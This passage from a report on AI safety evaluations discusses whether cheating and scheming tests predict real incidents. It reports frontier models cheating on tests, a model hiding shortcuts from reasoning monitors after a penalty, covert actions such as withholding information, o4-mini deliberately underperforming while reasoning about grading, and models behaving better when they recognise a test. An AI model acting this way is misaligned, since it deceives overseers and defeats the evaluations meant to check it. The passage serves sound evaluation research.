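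Such evidence is easy to give too much credit in hindsight. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five of the leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. The article appeared on July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, so readers could not have used it as a warning. Even if the article had come out earlier, it could only have raised the estimated risk for all the companies, because a test that every model fails can't show which company will have an incident.

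A newer public test does distinguish between models. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Researchers could record that ranking now and then count each model's later incidents, including those of models that scored well. They would have to adjust for how much people use each model and how openly its developer reports problems, since wider use and more openness both lead to more reports.

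### When training targets the measure

Once a developer trains against a measure of misbehavior, a lower rate may mean that the model behaves better or only that it hides more of its misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

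If both figures refer to the same tasks, the model took fewer shortcuts after the penalty but hid more of them. For every 100 shortcuts it took before, it would have discussed about 89 and left 11 unmentioned. Afterward the total would have fallen by 45% to about 55, with 35 discussed and 20 unmentioned. Anyone who counted only the discussed shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement and missed the rise in hidden ones. Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

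Hidden reasoning can weaken many safety tests at once, whereas a gamed mathematics test misleads people only about mathematics. The deployment simulation's graders read the model's reasoning to detect behaviors such as fabricating facts. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders in the WildChat test, the average error for such behaviors rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Reasoning that leaves out the misconduct could mislead graders more than missing reasoning does, because they may take it as evidence that the model behaved well. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how well misbehavior could be detected from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

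Improvements from training can also carry over to new tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research taught two models to consult written rules against deception before acting. They tested the models in 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and measured how often they took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. If the training had only taught the models to pass familiar tests, the rates should have fallen much less.

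However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Further capability training also undid a little of the improvement. On one test, o4-mini deliberately underperformed in 14 of 600 runs, compared with none before, and in many of those runs it reasoned about how the test would be graded.

The tests were new to the models but still recognizable as tests. When Williams and colleagues later used tests from the same study, GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the transcripts as tests, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. Replaying ordinary conversations would be a better check for common kinds of deception, but the most serious kinds may be too rare to appear.
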